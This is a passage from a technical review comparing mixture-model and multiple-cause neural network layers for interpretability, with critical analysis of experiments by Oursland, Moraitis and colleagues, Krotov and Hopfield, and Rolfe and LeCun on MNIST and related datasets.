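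Hinton and Ghahramani illustrated the problem with images of 6 by 6 pixels. Each image contains only vertical or only horizontal bars, and each of the six possible bars is present with probability 0.3. Ignoring brightness, there are 64 vertical and 64 horizontal combinations, but both sets include the blank image and the full one, so only 126 are distinct. When they trained a mixture of 24 Gaussians, some units represented single bars and others represented frequent combinations. The mixture would need 126 units to cover every combination, although there are only 12 bars.

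Large mixtures also have less data for each unit. With 10,000 training examples spread evenly over 1,024 combinations, each component has about ten examples to average, while each unit of a multiple-cause model has about 5,000 examples that contain its feature. A combination that never occurs in training gets no component.

### Whole situations and parts

A mixture component stands for a whole situation, such as a cat on a chair by a window, whereas a multiple-cause unit stands for one part of a situation. Hinton and Ghahramani noted that a mixture with enough components can match the distribution of the data as closely as desired, but its units still don't make the separate causes explicit. In the example with ten features, no single unit represents "chair", so someone who wants to know whether the layer has detected one must add up the responsibilities of the 512 components whose combinations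 include a chair.

The mean of a mixture component has the advantage of describing a complete input, whereas a unit for a part has to leave most of the input unspecified. *A Multiple Cause Mixture Model for Unsupervised Learning* (Saund, 1995) allows for this with weights of zero, which mean "don't know" or "don't care". The nine test images each had a black rectangle in one of three positions on the left and another in one of three positions on the right. A mixture needs nine components to tell these images apart. Saund's model learned six units, one for each position on each side, and every unit left the opposite side unspecified.

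Letting units combine doesn't by itself make them interpretable. Principal components analysis, which describes data as an average plus weighted patterns, reproduced the same nine images perfectly with four patterns. But each pattern mixed positions from both sides and didn't show that the two sides vary independently. Saund attributed this to the way the method adds patterns together. One unit's errors can cancel another's, so nothing pushes a unit to leave out pixels it predicts badly.

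Multiple-cause units are also harder to interpret one at a time, because a unit's response depends on which other units exist. In an example from Saund, a unit predicts that three pixels are all black, and the input has two black pixels and one white. If this is the only unit, its best response is two-thirds, a compromise between its two correct predictions and its wrong one. When Saund adds a unit that predicts exactly the two black pixels, the first unit's best response falls to zero, even though its weights and the input are the same.

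### Noisy-OR and explaining away

A multiple-cause model needs a rule for what happens when several causes affect the same pixel. In the noisy-OR rule, each active cause gets an independent chance to turn the pixel on, and the pixel stays off only if all of them fail:

P(on) = 1 − Πⱼ (1 − wⱼ zⱼ)

Here zⱼ is 1 if cause j is present and 0 if it is absent, and wⱼ is the probability that cause j alone turns the pixel on. Two causes with weights of 0.8 each together turn it on with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.96.

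Suppose causes A and B are each present with probability 0.1, independently, and nothing else can turn the pixel on. If the pixel is on, Bayes' rule gives the following:

| Causes present | Prior probability | Chance that the pixel is on | Product | Probability given that the pixel is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.072 | 0.47 |
| B only | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.072 | 0.47 |
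| Both | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.0096 | 0.06 |

Seeing the pixel on raises the probability of A from 0.10 to 0.53. If B then turns out to be present, the probability of A falls to 0.12, because B already accounts for the pixel. A and B are independent before the pixel is observed, but once it is seen on, the presence of one makes the other less likely. This effect is called explaining away.

*Varieties of Helmholtz Machine* (Dayan and Hinton, 1996) shows that explaining away makes recognition difficult, using a similar example in which each cause, when present, always turns the pixel on. When the pixel is on, the correct probabilities are 0.47 for A alone, 0.47 for B alone and 0.05 for both. A network that decides about each cause separately can give each one the correct probability, 0.53, and still get the combinations wrong. It would choose both causes 28% of the time and neither 22% of the time,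 although the pixel can't be on without a cause.

In a mixture model, exactly one component is responsible for each input, so Bayes' rule gives the exact probability of each component, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of components. When h causes can act together, an exact calculation generally has to consider 2ʰ combinations, so most multiple-cause models rely on approximations. A unit's activity in such a model therefore reflects errors in the approximation as well as the model itself.

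### Designs between one cause and many

Several designs keep some competition while letting more than one unit describe an input. *Discovering Discrete Distributed Representations with Iterative Competitive Learning* (Mozer, 1990) uses several groups of competing units in sequence. In the first group, the unit whose weights are closest to the input wins, and the network subtracts those weights from the input. Each later group does the same with what remains. The sum of the winners' weights approximates the original input.

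For example, suppose the inputs are the four corners of a rectangle, (−1, −0.5), (−1, 0.5), (1, −0.5) and (1, 0.5). The first group of two units learns (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The subtraction leaves (0, −0.5) and (0, 0.5), which the second group learns. The winner in the first group distinguishes left from right, and the winner in the second distinguishes down from up. Mozer also trained 80 groups of two units on patches of a photograph, so 160 units could produce 2⁸⁰ codes. He valued discrete codes partly because they are relatively easy to analyze. But a unit in a late group describes a correction to what the earlier winners left over, so its weights may be hard to interpret without theirs. Mozer acknowledged that the method is essentially an existing compression technique called multistep vector quantization.

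Dayan and Zemel (1995), in *Competition and Multiple Cause Models*, instead changed the rule by which causes combine. Their rule is more cooperative than a mixture of experts, where one cause must generate each output, and more competitive than noisy-OR. Each active cause adds wⱼ to the odds that a pixel is on:

P(on) = 1 − 1 / (1 + Σⱼ wⱼ zⱼ)

A cause that turns the pixel on with probability 0.8 contributes odds of 4 to 1. Adding the odds of two such causes gives 8 to 1, or a probability of 0.89, compared with 0.96 under noisy-OR. Lücke and Sahani went further in *Maximal Causes for Non-linear Component Extraction* (2008) and let only the strongest active cause determine each pixel. The table shows the result of each rule for causes A and B.

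| Rule | Chance that the pixel is on when both causes are present | Probability of A when the pixel is on and B is present |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy-OR | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| Dayan and Zemel | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Strongest cause only | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Mixture | Both causes can't be present | 0 |

Under the strongest-cause rule, the probability of A returns exactly to its prior, so the pixel provides no further evidence about A. A mixture goes further and treats the presence of B as proof that A is absent. The strongest-cause rule still assigns each pixel to one cause, but it can assign different pixels of the same image to different causes.

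Hinton and Ghahramani's alternative was the rectified Gaussian belief net. Each hidden unit samples a number from a Gaussian and outputs zero if the number is negative, so many units can be active at different levels while the rest output zero. Connections within a layer implement explaining away. The connection between two units is minus the dot product of their generative weights, so units inhibit each other only to the extent that their predictions overlap. If each bar unit has weights of 1 on its bar's six pixels and 0 elsewhere, units for two parallel bars don't inhibit each other. Units for a horizontal and a vertical bar, which share one pixel, have a connection of −1, and two units for the same bar have a connection of −6. In a softmax layer, increasing one unit's responsibility reduces that of all the others, even those that describe different parts of the input.

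On the bars images, 12 of the network's 24 first-layer units each learned one bar, and the other 12 stayed inactive. One unit in the layer above learned to distinguish the two orientations. It was active for 85% of new images with vertical bars and inactive for 89% of those with horizontal bars. The task was tiny, and recognition was slow because each image took 16 rounds of random sampling. Still, the result shows that a model can recover nameable parts from data on which a mixture of the same size learned some combinations of parts.

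The brain may also use something between one cause per input and many. The theory of spiking neurons by Nessler and colleagues relied on inhibition so strong that only one neuron could fire at a time, which corresponds to a mixture model. *A probabilistic model for learning in cortical microcircuit motifs* (Legenstein, Jonke and colleagues, 2017) analyzed a circuit with the softer inhibition that experimenters had measured in one layer of the cortex. In earlier simulations of this circuit, an average of 17 neurons responded to each orientation of a bar, compared with at most two under strict inhibition. Legenstein and colleagues showed that the circuit approximates inference in a model similar to noisy-OR, with a prior that keeps the number of active neurons near a preferred value. One difference from noisy-OR is that each input is on with probability 0.5, rather than off, when no cause is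 active.

In a test on images of 8 by 8 pixels containing one to three bars, a simplified version learned a separate neuron for each of the 16 bars, but some of its 20 neurons specialized in combinations. The learning rule uses only information available at each connection, so it ignores what the other active neurons already account for. Its updates pointed an average of 57 degrees away from those of the exact rule. They were close enough for the circuit to learn the bars, but it only roughly follows the theory.

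### Sparse coding

The best-known multiple-cause model is sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied to natural images in 1996. It describes an input x as a weighted sum of learned patterns d₁, d₂ and so on, and favors descriptions that use only a few of them. A common version chooses the activities aⱼ that minimize

½ ‖x − Σⱼ aⱼ dⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ |aⱼ|

The first term measures the error in rebuilding the input, and the second penalizes activity, weighted by λ. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten of 1,000 patterns, whereas a mixture with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible winners.

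Units in sparse coding compete, but their outputs are not shares that sum to one. Suppose the patterns are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the input is (1, 0) and the sparsity penalty is 0.1. An ordinary layer with these patterns as weights would output 1 and 0.6, because the second pattern partly resembles the input. The best sparse code is 0.9 and 0, because the first pattern leaves too little of the input unexplained to justify using the second. Finding such a code requires a search for each input. A sparse autoencoder replaces this search with a single pass through a trained layer.

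Adding patterns is also the wrong rule for some data. Lücke and Sahani point out that objects in photographs hide one another. Where two objects of brightness 200 overlap, adding their brightnesses gives 400, but the image shows 200.

### Different units, equally good fit

Naming a unit assumes that the data determined what the unit represents. But sometimes several sets of units fit the data equally well, and the choice between them then depends on where training started or on a convention.

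Reordering the components of a mixture doesn't change its likelihood. This is harmless when interpreting a single network, because each unit keeps its mean, its width and the inputs it wins. But anyone comparing two training runs has to match units by these properties instead of by index. Order is the only such ambiguity in a mixture of Gaussians, since two finite mixtures with the same density everywhere must contain the same distinct Gaussians in the same proportions. Two runs can still differ if they reach different local optima.

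Factor analysis has a more damaging ambiguity. It describes each input as a mean plus a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by an independent Gaussian number called a factor, plus noise. Suppose the inputs are scores in arithmetic, vocabulary and reasoning. One factor raises all three equally, with weights (1, 1, 1), and the other raises arithmetic while lowering vocabulary, with weights (1, −1, 0). Rotating the two factors by 45 degrees gives the weights (1.41, 0, 0.71) and (0, 1.41, 0.71). The first factor then looks like numerical ability and the second like verbal ability, and each also raises reasoning. Both versions predict exactly the same variances and correlations, so we cannot tell from any amount of data whether the factors are "general ability plus a contrast" or "numerical plus verbal ability".

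Statisticians often remove this freedom with a constraint, which *Deep Gaussian Mixture Models* (Viroli and McLachlan, 2017) also adopts. When the noise is equal for all inputs, the constraint makes the directions perpendicular and orders them by length. In the example, this selects general ability plus a contrast, even if separate numerical and verbal abilities produced the scores. The constraint makes the answer repeatable but not more meaningful. The two directions span the same plane in every version, so it is safe to interpret the plane but not the individual directions.

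Sparse coding largely avoids the problem because rotating the patterns changes its penalty on activity. An input that uses one pattern with activity 1 has a penalty of 1. If the patterns are rotated by 45 degrees, the same input needs two patterns with activity 0.71 each, and the penalty rises to 1.41. The preference for few active units therefore selects particular axes, which will match the true causes only if those causes are sparse.

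Stacked mixtures, in which the components of one layer act on the output of another, are ambiguous in a different way. A layer of two components followed by a layer of three gives six paths through the network, as does a layer of three followed by a layer of two, and the data may not show which arrangement is right. Viroli and McLachlan argue that a deep mixture published by Aäron van den Oord and Benjamin Schrauwen in 2014 has serious problems of this kind, and they concede that their own model does too unless they restrict it.

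For example, two different stacks can produce the same six equally common clusters on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. One adds a shift of 0 or 3 to a shift of 0, 1 or 2. The other adds a shift of 0 or 1 to a shift of 0, 2 or 4. The first stack has a unit that means "upper half". The second has no such unit, but it has one that means "odd-numbered cluster". An interpretation of the complete paths therefore applies to both stacks, even though their individual units mean different things.

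To remedy this, Viroli and McLachlan use the constraint on directions and give each deeper layer fewer dimensions than the one before. If the number of groups is known, they also suggest giving the first layer one component per group and using the deeper layers to describe the groups' shapes. With more than two layers, however, fixing the first layer still leaves the deeper ones ambiguous.

### Recovering part of the lost capacity

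Defenders of mixture layers can reply that the counting argument applies to a single flat mixture, and that mixtures can be stacked. A stack of three layers with three, three and two components has eight components but 18 paths, each ending in its own Gaussian. Researchers have trained such stacks on real data. The stack needs fewer components because the paths share parameters, so the 18 Gaussians can't be adjusted independently, and the stack does well only if the data have a matching structure.

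Several small groups of competing units can describe an input in fewer bits than one large group. Hinton and Zemel (1994), in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy*, trained four groups of six units on small images of curves. One unit wins in each group, and the network adds the winners' weights, so 24 units give 1,296 possible codes. Each group learned to represent the height of one section of the curve. Describing a new image took about 25 bits, 7 for the winners and 18 for the remaining errors, whereas a single group of 24 units needed 40. Four separate groups that each saw only one vertical slice of the image needed about five bits more than the cooperating groups, so splitting the image among separate groups achieved most of the saving.

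Adding the winners creates a new ambiguity. All the sums stay the same if the same pattern is added to the weights of every unit in one group and subtracted from those of every unit in another. A single unit's weights therefore can't be interpreted reliably on their own, though the differences between units in the same group can. Mozer's sequence of groups avoids this because each group after the first learns from remainders that average zero.

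Ross and Zemel (2002), in *Multiple Cause Vector Quantization*, made groups of competing units also compete with each other for pixels. One group supplies the value of each pixel, so the model doesn't add up contributions that could be divided among the groups in different ways. They trained three groups of five units on images of a box, a triangle and a cross, each of which could move up and down. Each group specialized in one shape. The model also accurately rebuilt an image with all three shapes near the top, a combination they had left out of the training data. At a similar total description length, its average error on test images was 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a single group.

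On photographs of faces, the groups learned parts such as the eyes, but the advantage was smaller. Their error was 0.23, compared with 0.28 for a single group and 0.12 for principal components analysis. The method also assumes that each part stays in roughly the same place across images, which limits it to data such as carefully aligned faces.

A third option gives each component a local subspace, meaning a few directions in which its inputs can vary around the mean. Statisticians call this a mixture of factor analyzers, and researchers have recently fitted such mixtures to the activations of language models. One component for the digit 7 with a direction for slant could replace several components for differently slanted 7s. The component still has a mean that a person can inspect, and its responsibility still has an exact formula. If it has one direction, only the sign is arbitrary, but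 if it has two or more, the axes can rotate as in the test score example. The names for those axes are then arbitrary, even if the name for the component is sound.

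## Experiments on a single layer

The theory doesn't determine what a trained layer's units look like on real data. Most experiments use a single layer and MNIST, a set of grey images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so a unit that receives the whole image has 784 weights, which anyone can view as a picture to look for a digit. MNIST is an easy test. Logistic regression, a single layer of weighted sums trained with labels, classifies about 92% of the test images correctly from the raw pixels.

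### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most direct experiment compares a competitive layer with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a common tool for finding readable features inside trained networks. An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an input x into a list of activities z, and the decoder uses those activities to rebuild the input:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Each row of W holds one unit's encoder weights. Each column of D is the pattern that the unit adds to the reconstruction when it is active, and together these patterns form the dictionary. Training minimizes

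‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with activity, as in sparse coding. Halving every activity and doubling every pattern would reduce this penalty without changing the reconstruction. Rolfe and LeCun (2013), in *Discriminative Recurrent Sparse Auto-Encoders*, prevented this by limiting the length of each pattern. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, dropped the penalty. Their network keeps the k largest activities for each input and sets the rest to zero.

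A unit's pattern is in its decoder weights. Its encoder weights, which detect the pattern, can look quite different. Suppose the dictionary contains the patterns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier sparse coding example. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, the encoder that recovers the activities exactly has weights (1, −0.75) for the first unit and (0, 1.25) for the second. The input (1, 0) then gives activities of 1 and 0, and the input (0.6, 0.8) gives 0 and 1. The first unit needs its negative weight to cancel the overlap between the two patterns.

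### A competitive layer without a decoder

In January 2026 Oursland tested his theory on one layer of 64 ReLU units with no decoder. Each unit's output dⱼ counts as a distance, so an output of zero means a perfect match. The loss combines the competition term −log Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ) with the variance and decorrelation penalties meant to prevent collapse. Oursland had already shown that the competition term's gradients equal the responsibilities. He trained four versions of the layer for 100 passes through MNIST, with three random starts each.

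| Terms in the loss | Dead units | Redundancy | Responsibility entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition only | 64 of 64 | not reported | 4.16 |
| Competition and variance | 0 | 1,875 | 3.77 |
| All three | 0 | 29 | 3.85 |
| Variance and decorrelation only | 0 | 28 | 1.99 |

A unit counts as dead if the variance of its output across images is below 0.01. Redundancy is the sum of the squared correlations between different units, counting each pair twice. It would be 4,032 if all 64 units were perfect copies of each other.

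The results match the predictions about collapse. The variance penalty kept every unit alive, and the decorrelation penalty reduced redundancy by a factor of 64. The second version's redundancy of 1,875 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.68 between two units, so its units overlapped heavily, but Oursland's description of them as nearly identical is too strong. In the full version the typical correlation was about 0.08.

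Oursland then compared the full version with an SAE that also had 64 units, training each from five random starts. To test how much information the units carried about the digits, he froze each network and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose only input was the units' outputs.

| | Competitive layer | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 93.4% | 90.3% |
| Average number of active units per image | 17.2 | 32.2 |
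| Reconstruction error | 0.143 | 0.026 |
| Trainable parameters | 50,240 | 101,200 |

A probe on the competitive layer is only about 1.4 percentage points more accurate than logistic regression on raw pixels, though it uses 64 numbers per image instead of 784. The SAE's probe is less accurate than the regression on raw pixels, which makes the SAE a weak baseline. Oursland tuned neither model and says that other settings might narrow or widen the gap. SAEs used for interpretability also usually have more patterns than input dimensions and activate only a small fraction of them at a time, whereas this one had 64 patterns for 784 pixels and activated half of them for a typical image.

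The reconstruction errors are hard to compare because the SAE had a trained decoder and the competitive layer did not. Oursland rebuilt the images from the competitive layer by running its weights in reverse. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, always outputting a black image would give an error of about 0.11, which is lower than the error of this reconstruction. Some of that error may come from the crude method. Measuring how much of the image the layer's outputs preserve would require training a decoder on them. The probe accuracy shows only that the outputs preserve much of what distinguishes one digit from another.

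### The pictures of the weights

Pictures of the weights are the main evidence for interpretability. Oursland describes the competitive layer's weights as clear digit prototypes, including upright and slanted 1s and loopy and angular 2s. The SAE's encoder weights looked mostly like faint noise, with traces of digits in some units. He had predicted that the competitive layer's features would resemble whole patterns instead of strokes, and he considers this prediction confirmed.

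However, Oursland pictured the SAE's encoder rather than its decoder, although he says the SAE's structure resides in the decoder. Encoder weights can be misleading. In Rolfe and LeCun's network, the units whose decoder patterns looked like whole digits were the ones whose encoder weights matched their patterns worst. A fairer comparison would set the competitive layer's weights beside the SAE's decoder weights, or use an autoencoder like Makhzani and Frey's, in which the encoder and decoder share weights.

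The scale of the pictures may also have favored the competitive layer. Pixels near the edge are black in nearly every image. A weight from a pixel that is always black receives no gradient, so it keeps its random starting value in both networks. Weights from pixels that are nearly always black change little. Oursland scaled each network's picture to that network's largest weight. His loss rewards large weights without limit, so the same leftover noise would look fainter in the competitive layer than in the SAE.

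Oursland looked at pictures of all 64 units, knowing which network each came from, and judged every one interpretable. He did not ask other people to rate or name the units, or check whether a unit that looks like a 3 responds differently to 3s than to other digits.

The outputs give reason to doubt that the units respond as their pictures suggest. About 17 of the 64 units are active for each image, so the average unit is active for 27% of images and silent for 73%. Each digit makes up only about 10% of MNIST, so whether we count activity or silence as a response, the average unit responds to far more images than there are of one variant of one digit.

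The sign of the weights also affects how to interpret a unit. Oursland describes a digit-shaped region of one sign surrounded by the opposite sign. If a unit has positive weights in the shape of a 3, an image of a 3 raises its output, which in this layer means a large distance and therefore a poor match. According to the theory, such a unit accounts for images that are not 3s, so its picture would still be readable but would show what the unit excludes.

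### How many units share each image

The entropies in the first table measure how widely responsibility for an image is spread across the units, so a lower entropy means sharper competition. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of units sharing responsibility equally. For the collapsed version, an entropy of 4.16 gives all 64 units, as expected when every unit outputs zero and they all match equally well. For the full version, an entropy of 3.85 gives 47.

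The number of active units explains this figure. If 17 units are active for a typical image, the other 47 output zero, which is a perfect match, and each contributes exp(0), or 1, to the softmax. If the active units' distances are large, those units contribute almost nothing, and each silent unit gets a responsibility of about 1/47, or 2%. The entropy is then the logarithm of 47, which is 3.85. The two measurements come from separate runs with the same settings, but they agree so closely that the active units must hold very little of the responsibility.

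For each image, the layer therefore excludes about 17 units and divides the credit equally among the remaining units, roughly 47 of them. This means that no single prototype, or even a small group of them, can be picked out as accounting for a particular 7.

This also means that the competition term barely changes the units' weights by the end of training. In a Gaussian mixture, a component with high responsibility for an input moves towards it. In Oursland's layer, a unit that outputs zero has no gradient, because a small change in its weights leaves the output at zero. The 47 units with nearly all the responsibility for the image therefore get no gradient from the term, and the other 17 get little because they have almost no responsibility. The gradient with respect to each distance still equals the responsibility, as the identity requires, but ReLU blocks it from reaching the weights of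 the units that match.

Without the competition term, the entropy falls to 1.99, which corresponds to about seven units per image. Oursland notes that this competition is sharper, and he regards the full version's softer responsibilities as characteristic of a mixture model. A simpler explanation is that the competition term rewards small distances, so it pulls many more outputs to zero. This would also explain why the full layer is fairly sparse without a sparsity penalty. Oursland attributes the sparsity to units specializing in different inputs, but he does not report how many units are active without the competition term.

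### Whether competition made the weights readable

Oursland's experiments do not test whether competition produced the digit-like weights. That would require comparing the full layer with the version that has only the two penalties, which also had no dead units and almost the same redundancy. Oursland reports neither pictures nor probe accuracy for that version. If its weights looked just as much like digits, the competition term would be unnecessary for readability.

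Makhzani and Frey's results suggest that whole-digit patterns could also come from having few active units. They trained autoencoders on MNIST and changed only k, the number of units allowed to be active. With k at 100, the units learned small local features. With k at 40, they learned longer strokes, and with k at 10 the features became too global. When fewer units can contribute to an image, each has to supply more of it. Whole-digit patterns are therefore not unique to mixture models. The number of active units also differed in Oursland's comparison, where the layer had 17 and the SAE had 32.

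The two kinds of model become more alike as k falls. Makhzani and Frey found that with k at 15, units could become tied to groups of training images early in training, much as in k-means, while units that were never picked stopped learning. They avoided this by starting with k at 100 and lowering it gradually over the first half of training. Choosing the k largest activities is a form of competition, so their experiment is evidence that competition affects what units learn, but this kind of competition does not require each unit to have a probability model of the input.

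Probe accuracy can't settle the question because it hardly changes with training. Oursland trained the full layer with two optimizers at learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1. The average final loss ranged from −520 to −1,420, but average accuracy stayed between 92.2% and 93.6%. Moraitis and colleagues point out that even a layer with random, untrained weights can support a good classifier, and Oursland did not include such a layer for comparison.

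### Naming units by the digits they win

SoftHebb, the layer in which a softmax sets how much each unit learns, comes closer to a real mixture. Moraitis and colleagues trained 2,000 units on MNIST without labels for 100 passes, then named each unit after the digit for which it won most often. The winning unit's name matched the correct digit for 96.3% of test images. A person could therefore predict the digit fairly reliably from the winner's name alone, which is better evidence that the units match human categories than a picture or a probe.

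The test uses many units, however, with an average of 200 per digit and only 30 training images per unit. With so few images, a unit can win a tight cluster of similar examples, nearly all of the same digit, which makes the unit easy to name. The test also doesn't distinguish a unit for slanted 7s from one for 7s with a crossbar, since both are named "7".

Adding a trained classifier on top of the 2,000 units raised the accuracy to 97.8%. An ordinary network with 2,000 hidden units, trained end to end with labels, reached 98.65%. Hard competition was slightly less accurate than soft competition, mainly when there was no classifier to compensate.

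SoftHebb, with only 100 units and a trained classifier, scored 91.1%, below the 93.4% that Oursland's layer reached with 64 units. The difference probably reflects how the layers represent an image. When one SoftHebb unit has most of the total activation, the classifier gets little information beyond which of 100 clusters the image belongs to. Oursland's layer gives the classifier the levels of about 17 active units, and the combination varies from image to image, so the layer is more like a multiple-cause code than a mixture.

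### Learning speed

Moraitis and colleagues also found that SoftHebb learned quickly. When each network saw the training images only once, SoftHebb with a simple classifier trained alongside it was more accurate than the ordinary network, even though they had tuned the ordinary network's batch size and learning rate for a single pass. This fits the theory, because a unit whose best weights are an average of its inputs can estimate them roughly from a few examples.

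Their second measure of speed is less convincing. The theory predicts that SoftHebb reduces the classification loss without seeing labels, but measuring that loss requires a classifier. They trained SoftHebb, trained a classifier on the finished layer, and then repeated SoftHebb's training from the same starting weights while tracking that classifier's loss. The loss fell faster than in the ordinary network, but SoftHebb's classifier already suited the layer's final state, whereas the ordinary network had to learn its classifier from scratch. The curve shows the layer approaching its final state, but it is weaker evidence of how the two methods compare.

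### Attacks that have to change the digit

The most interesting SoftHebb results for interpretability concern adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to make a network fail. Moraitis and colleagues used projected gradient descent, in which an attacker who knows all the network's weights repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that most increases the loss, while keeping the total change within a limit. On MNIST, barely visible changes with a limit of 16 out of 255 grey levels reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to about 50%. SoftHebb's accuracy fell that far only at a limit of 64, where the ordinary network got every image wrong. SoftHebb was also much more robust to random noise.

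The successful attacks on SoftHebb also looked different from those on the ordinary network. To make SoftHebb classify a 4 as a 0, the attacker had to turn the image into something a person would also see as a 0, whereas the image that fooled the ordinary network still looked like a 4. Along the way, the attack on SoftHebb produced images between the two digits, so it could serve as a crude way to generate new images.

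The attacks matter for interpretability because they test a prediction that follows from reading the weights. If a layer classifies images by comparing them with visible prototypes, its decision should change only when the image resembles a different prototype. An ordinary network that changes its answer after a change people can't see must be relying on something they don't see in the image, and a label based on its units' typical inputs would not reveal this. The attacks are also better evidence about causes than a correlation between units and digits, because they are interventions. But they change the image and test the whole network's decision. Nobody deleted or edited individual units to see whether each one has the role its picture suggests.

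Moraitis and colleagues ran two controls to find out where the robustness comes from. They first put a softmax in the hidden layer of an ordinary network. It reached only 94.4% on MNIST and remained much easier to fool, so the softmax alone does not explain the robustness. They then compared 100 SoftHebb units with 100 k-means prototypes and 100 principal components, training a classifier on each. K-means was nearly as accurate as SoftHebb, at 90.6% against 91.1%, but less robust, and principal components analysis reached 82.7%. However, k-means scored only 53.6% with a softmax, so the researchers gave it and principal components analysis ReLU outputs instead. The gap in robustness could therefore come from the prototypes, the outputs or both.

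In these small tests, SoftHebb was again more robust on Fashion-MNIST, which has grey pictures of clothing instead of digits, but its accuracy was 87.5%, the same as with hard competition and three points below the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, its accuracy was 50.3%, against 49.8% for hard competition. Moraitis and colleagues explain that a single layer suits MNIST because images of the same digit are already similar pixel by pixel, whereas photographs of the same kind of animal are not, and that adding more units brings diminishing returns. They proposed stacking several layers, which members of the group later did.

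### Readable weights that are not averages

Before SoftHebb, Krotov and Hopfield (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units*, trained a competitive layer with a different learning rule. For each image, the rule ranks the units by how strongly they respond. It moves the winner's weights towards the image and moves the weights of a lower-ranked unit, such as the runner-up, a smaller distance away from it. The other units' weights don't change. Krotov and Hopfield trained 2,000 units without labels, froze them and trained a classifier on top. The test error on MNIST was 1.52%, almost the same as the 1.5% for a network of the same size trained with labels throughout. On CIFAR-10, the competitive layer's accuracy was 50.8%, against 55.3% for the network trained with labels throughout.

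The result was important because it showed that local competition could produce features about as useful as those of standard training, at least for digits. But the rule does not fit a generative model. Pixel values are never negative, so a unit that averaged images would have no negative weights. Among 20 units that Krotov and Hopfield displayed, the largest weight was 0.585 and the most negative was −0.48. The negative weights come from pushing the lower-ranked unit away from the input, and they mark where a digit has no ink. As in classifier training, this makes the units better at separating inputs but worse at describing them.

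The units' pictures were fairly readable, but many did not correspond to one digit. Krotov and Hopfield point out a unit for a slanted line, one for a corner, and one that counts as evidence for 7 and against 0. One unit responded to both 4s and 5s, and another to both 2s and 4s. They conclude that the network does not classify by matching whole templates and that many units contribute to each decision. The layer was therefore interpretable in the sense of having readable weights, but its units were often not monosemantic.

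Krotov and Hopfield also found that their units had zero weights around the edges of the image, where there is almost never any ink. The ordinary network had large weights there, which they suggest attackers could exploit. The same difference may help to explain SoftHebb's robustness, because a unit whose weights are proportional to an average image must also have weights near zero wherever the images are black. Competitive units also look cleaner partly because their weights are near zero at irrelevant pixels.

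*Neuromodulation via Krotov-Hopfield Improves Accuracy and Robustness of RBMs* (2025) applies the Krotov-Hopfield rule to restricted Boltzmann machines, the multiple-cause models from Montúfar and Morton's proof.

### Prototypes and parts in one layer

Rolfe and LeCun's network is an early example of combining units that stand for whole inputs with units that stand for parts. It is an SAE with 400 hidden units whose encoder runs in a loop. The units first respond to the image, then excite or inhibit one another for ten more rounds, which lets them explain away one another's contributions. Rolfe and LeCun first trained it without labels to rebuild MNIST digits from few active units, then added a second output that predicts the digit and continued training on both tasks.

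After the first stage, all the units represented parts, with decoder patterns that looked like pen strokes. After training with labels, the units formed a continuum from parts to prototypes. Most still represented strokes, but a smaller number were prototypes, with patterns that looked like whole digits. The prototypes competed with one another, so few stayed active, and their patterns were sharper than the average image of each digit. The part units represented how the input differed from the prototype, for example by moving ink from one place to another, so the same prototype could be used for very different versions of a digit.

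With this arrangement, the network doesn't need a separate component for every combination of digit and style, as a mixture does. It also makes the prototypes more informative than parts alone. Rolfe and LeCun show that, before training with labels, the first seven strokes the network used to rebuild a 6 could equally have been the start of a 5. Once the network starts from a prototype of a 6, the strokes that would open its lower loop tend to switch the prototype off.

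The network was accurate for its size, with a test error of 1.08%. Reducing the number of rounds from eleven to two raised the error to 1.32%, but the prototype units still appeared. They did not appear without labels, however many rounds were used. The network learned the competition among prototypes through training to classify digits, rather than having it built in. The experiment therefore shows that prototypes and parts can coexist in one layer, but the prototypes matched human categories because people had already labelled the images.

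## Experiments on deep networks built from mixture layers

A component's mean gets harder to read with each layer, because after the first layer it consists of activations instead of pixels. Researchers have built deep networks from competing components in three ways. Some stack layers that each learn without labels, some build probability models that can generate an image from the top layer down, and some put a mixture on top of an ordinary trained network. Most of these experiments date from 2016 to 2024. Most of the newer results concern accuracy rather than what the units represent.

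### Stacking layers that learn without labels

Stacking SoftHebb layers without changing them made results worse. In *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* (Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022), one layer of 2,000 units, each connected to every pixel, gave 43.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding a second such layer lowered this to 32.9%.

They then made the layers convolutional. Each first-layer unit compares its weights with the 5-by-5-pixel patch at every position in the image. A pooling step after each layer summarises neighbouring responses and halves the resolution. Each layer has four times as many units as the one below, so the three layers of the CIFAR-10 network have 96, 384 and 1,536 units. A layer learns from a single pass through the images and then stays fixed while the next one learns. No error signal passes between layers, and only a linear classifier at the top uses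 labels.

| Data | Hidden layers | SoftHebb | Same network trained by backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 80.3% | 84.0% |
| STL-10 | 4 | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 27.3% | not tested |

STL-10 has photographs in ten classes, with few labelled images and 100,000 unlabelled ones. SoftHebb did better there than backpropagation using only the labelled images, because it could learn from the unlabelled ones. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

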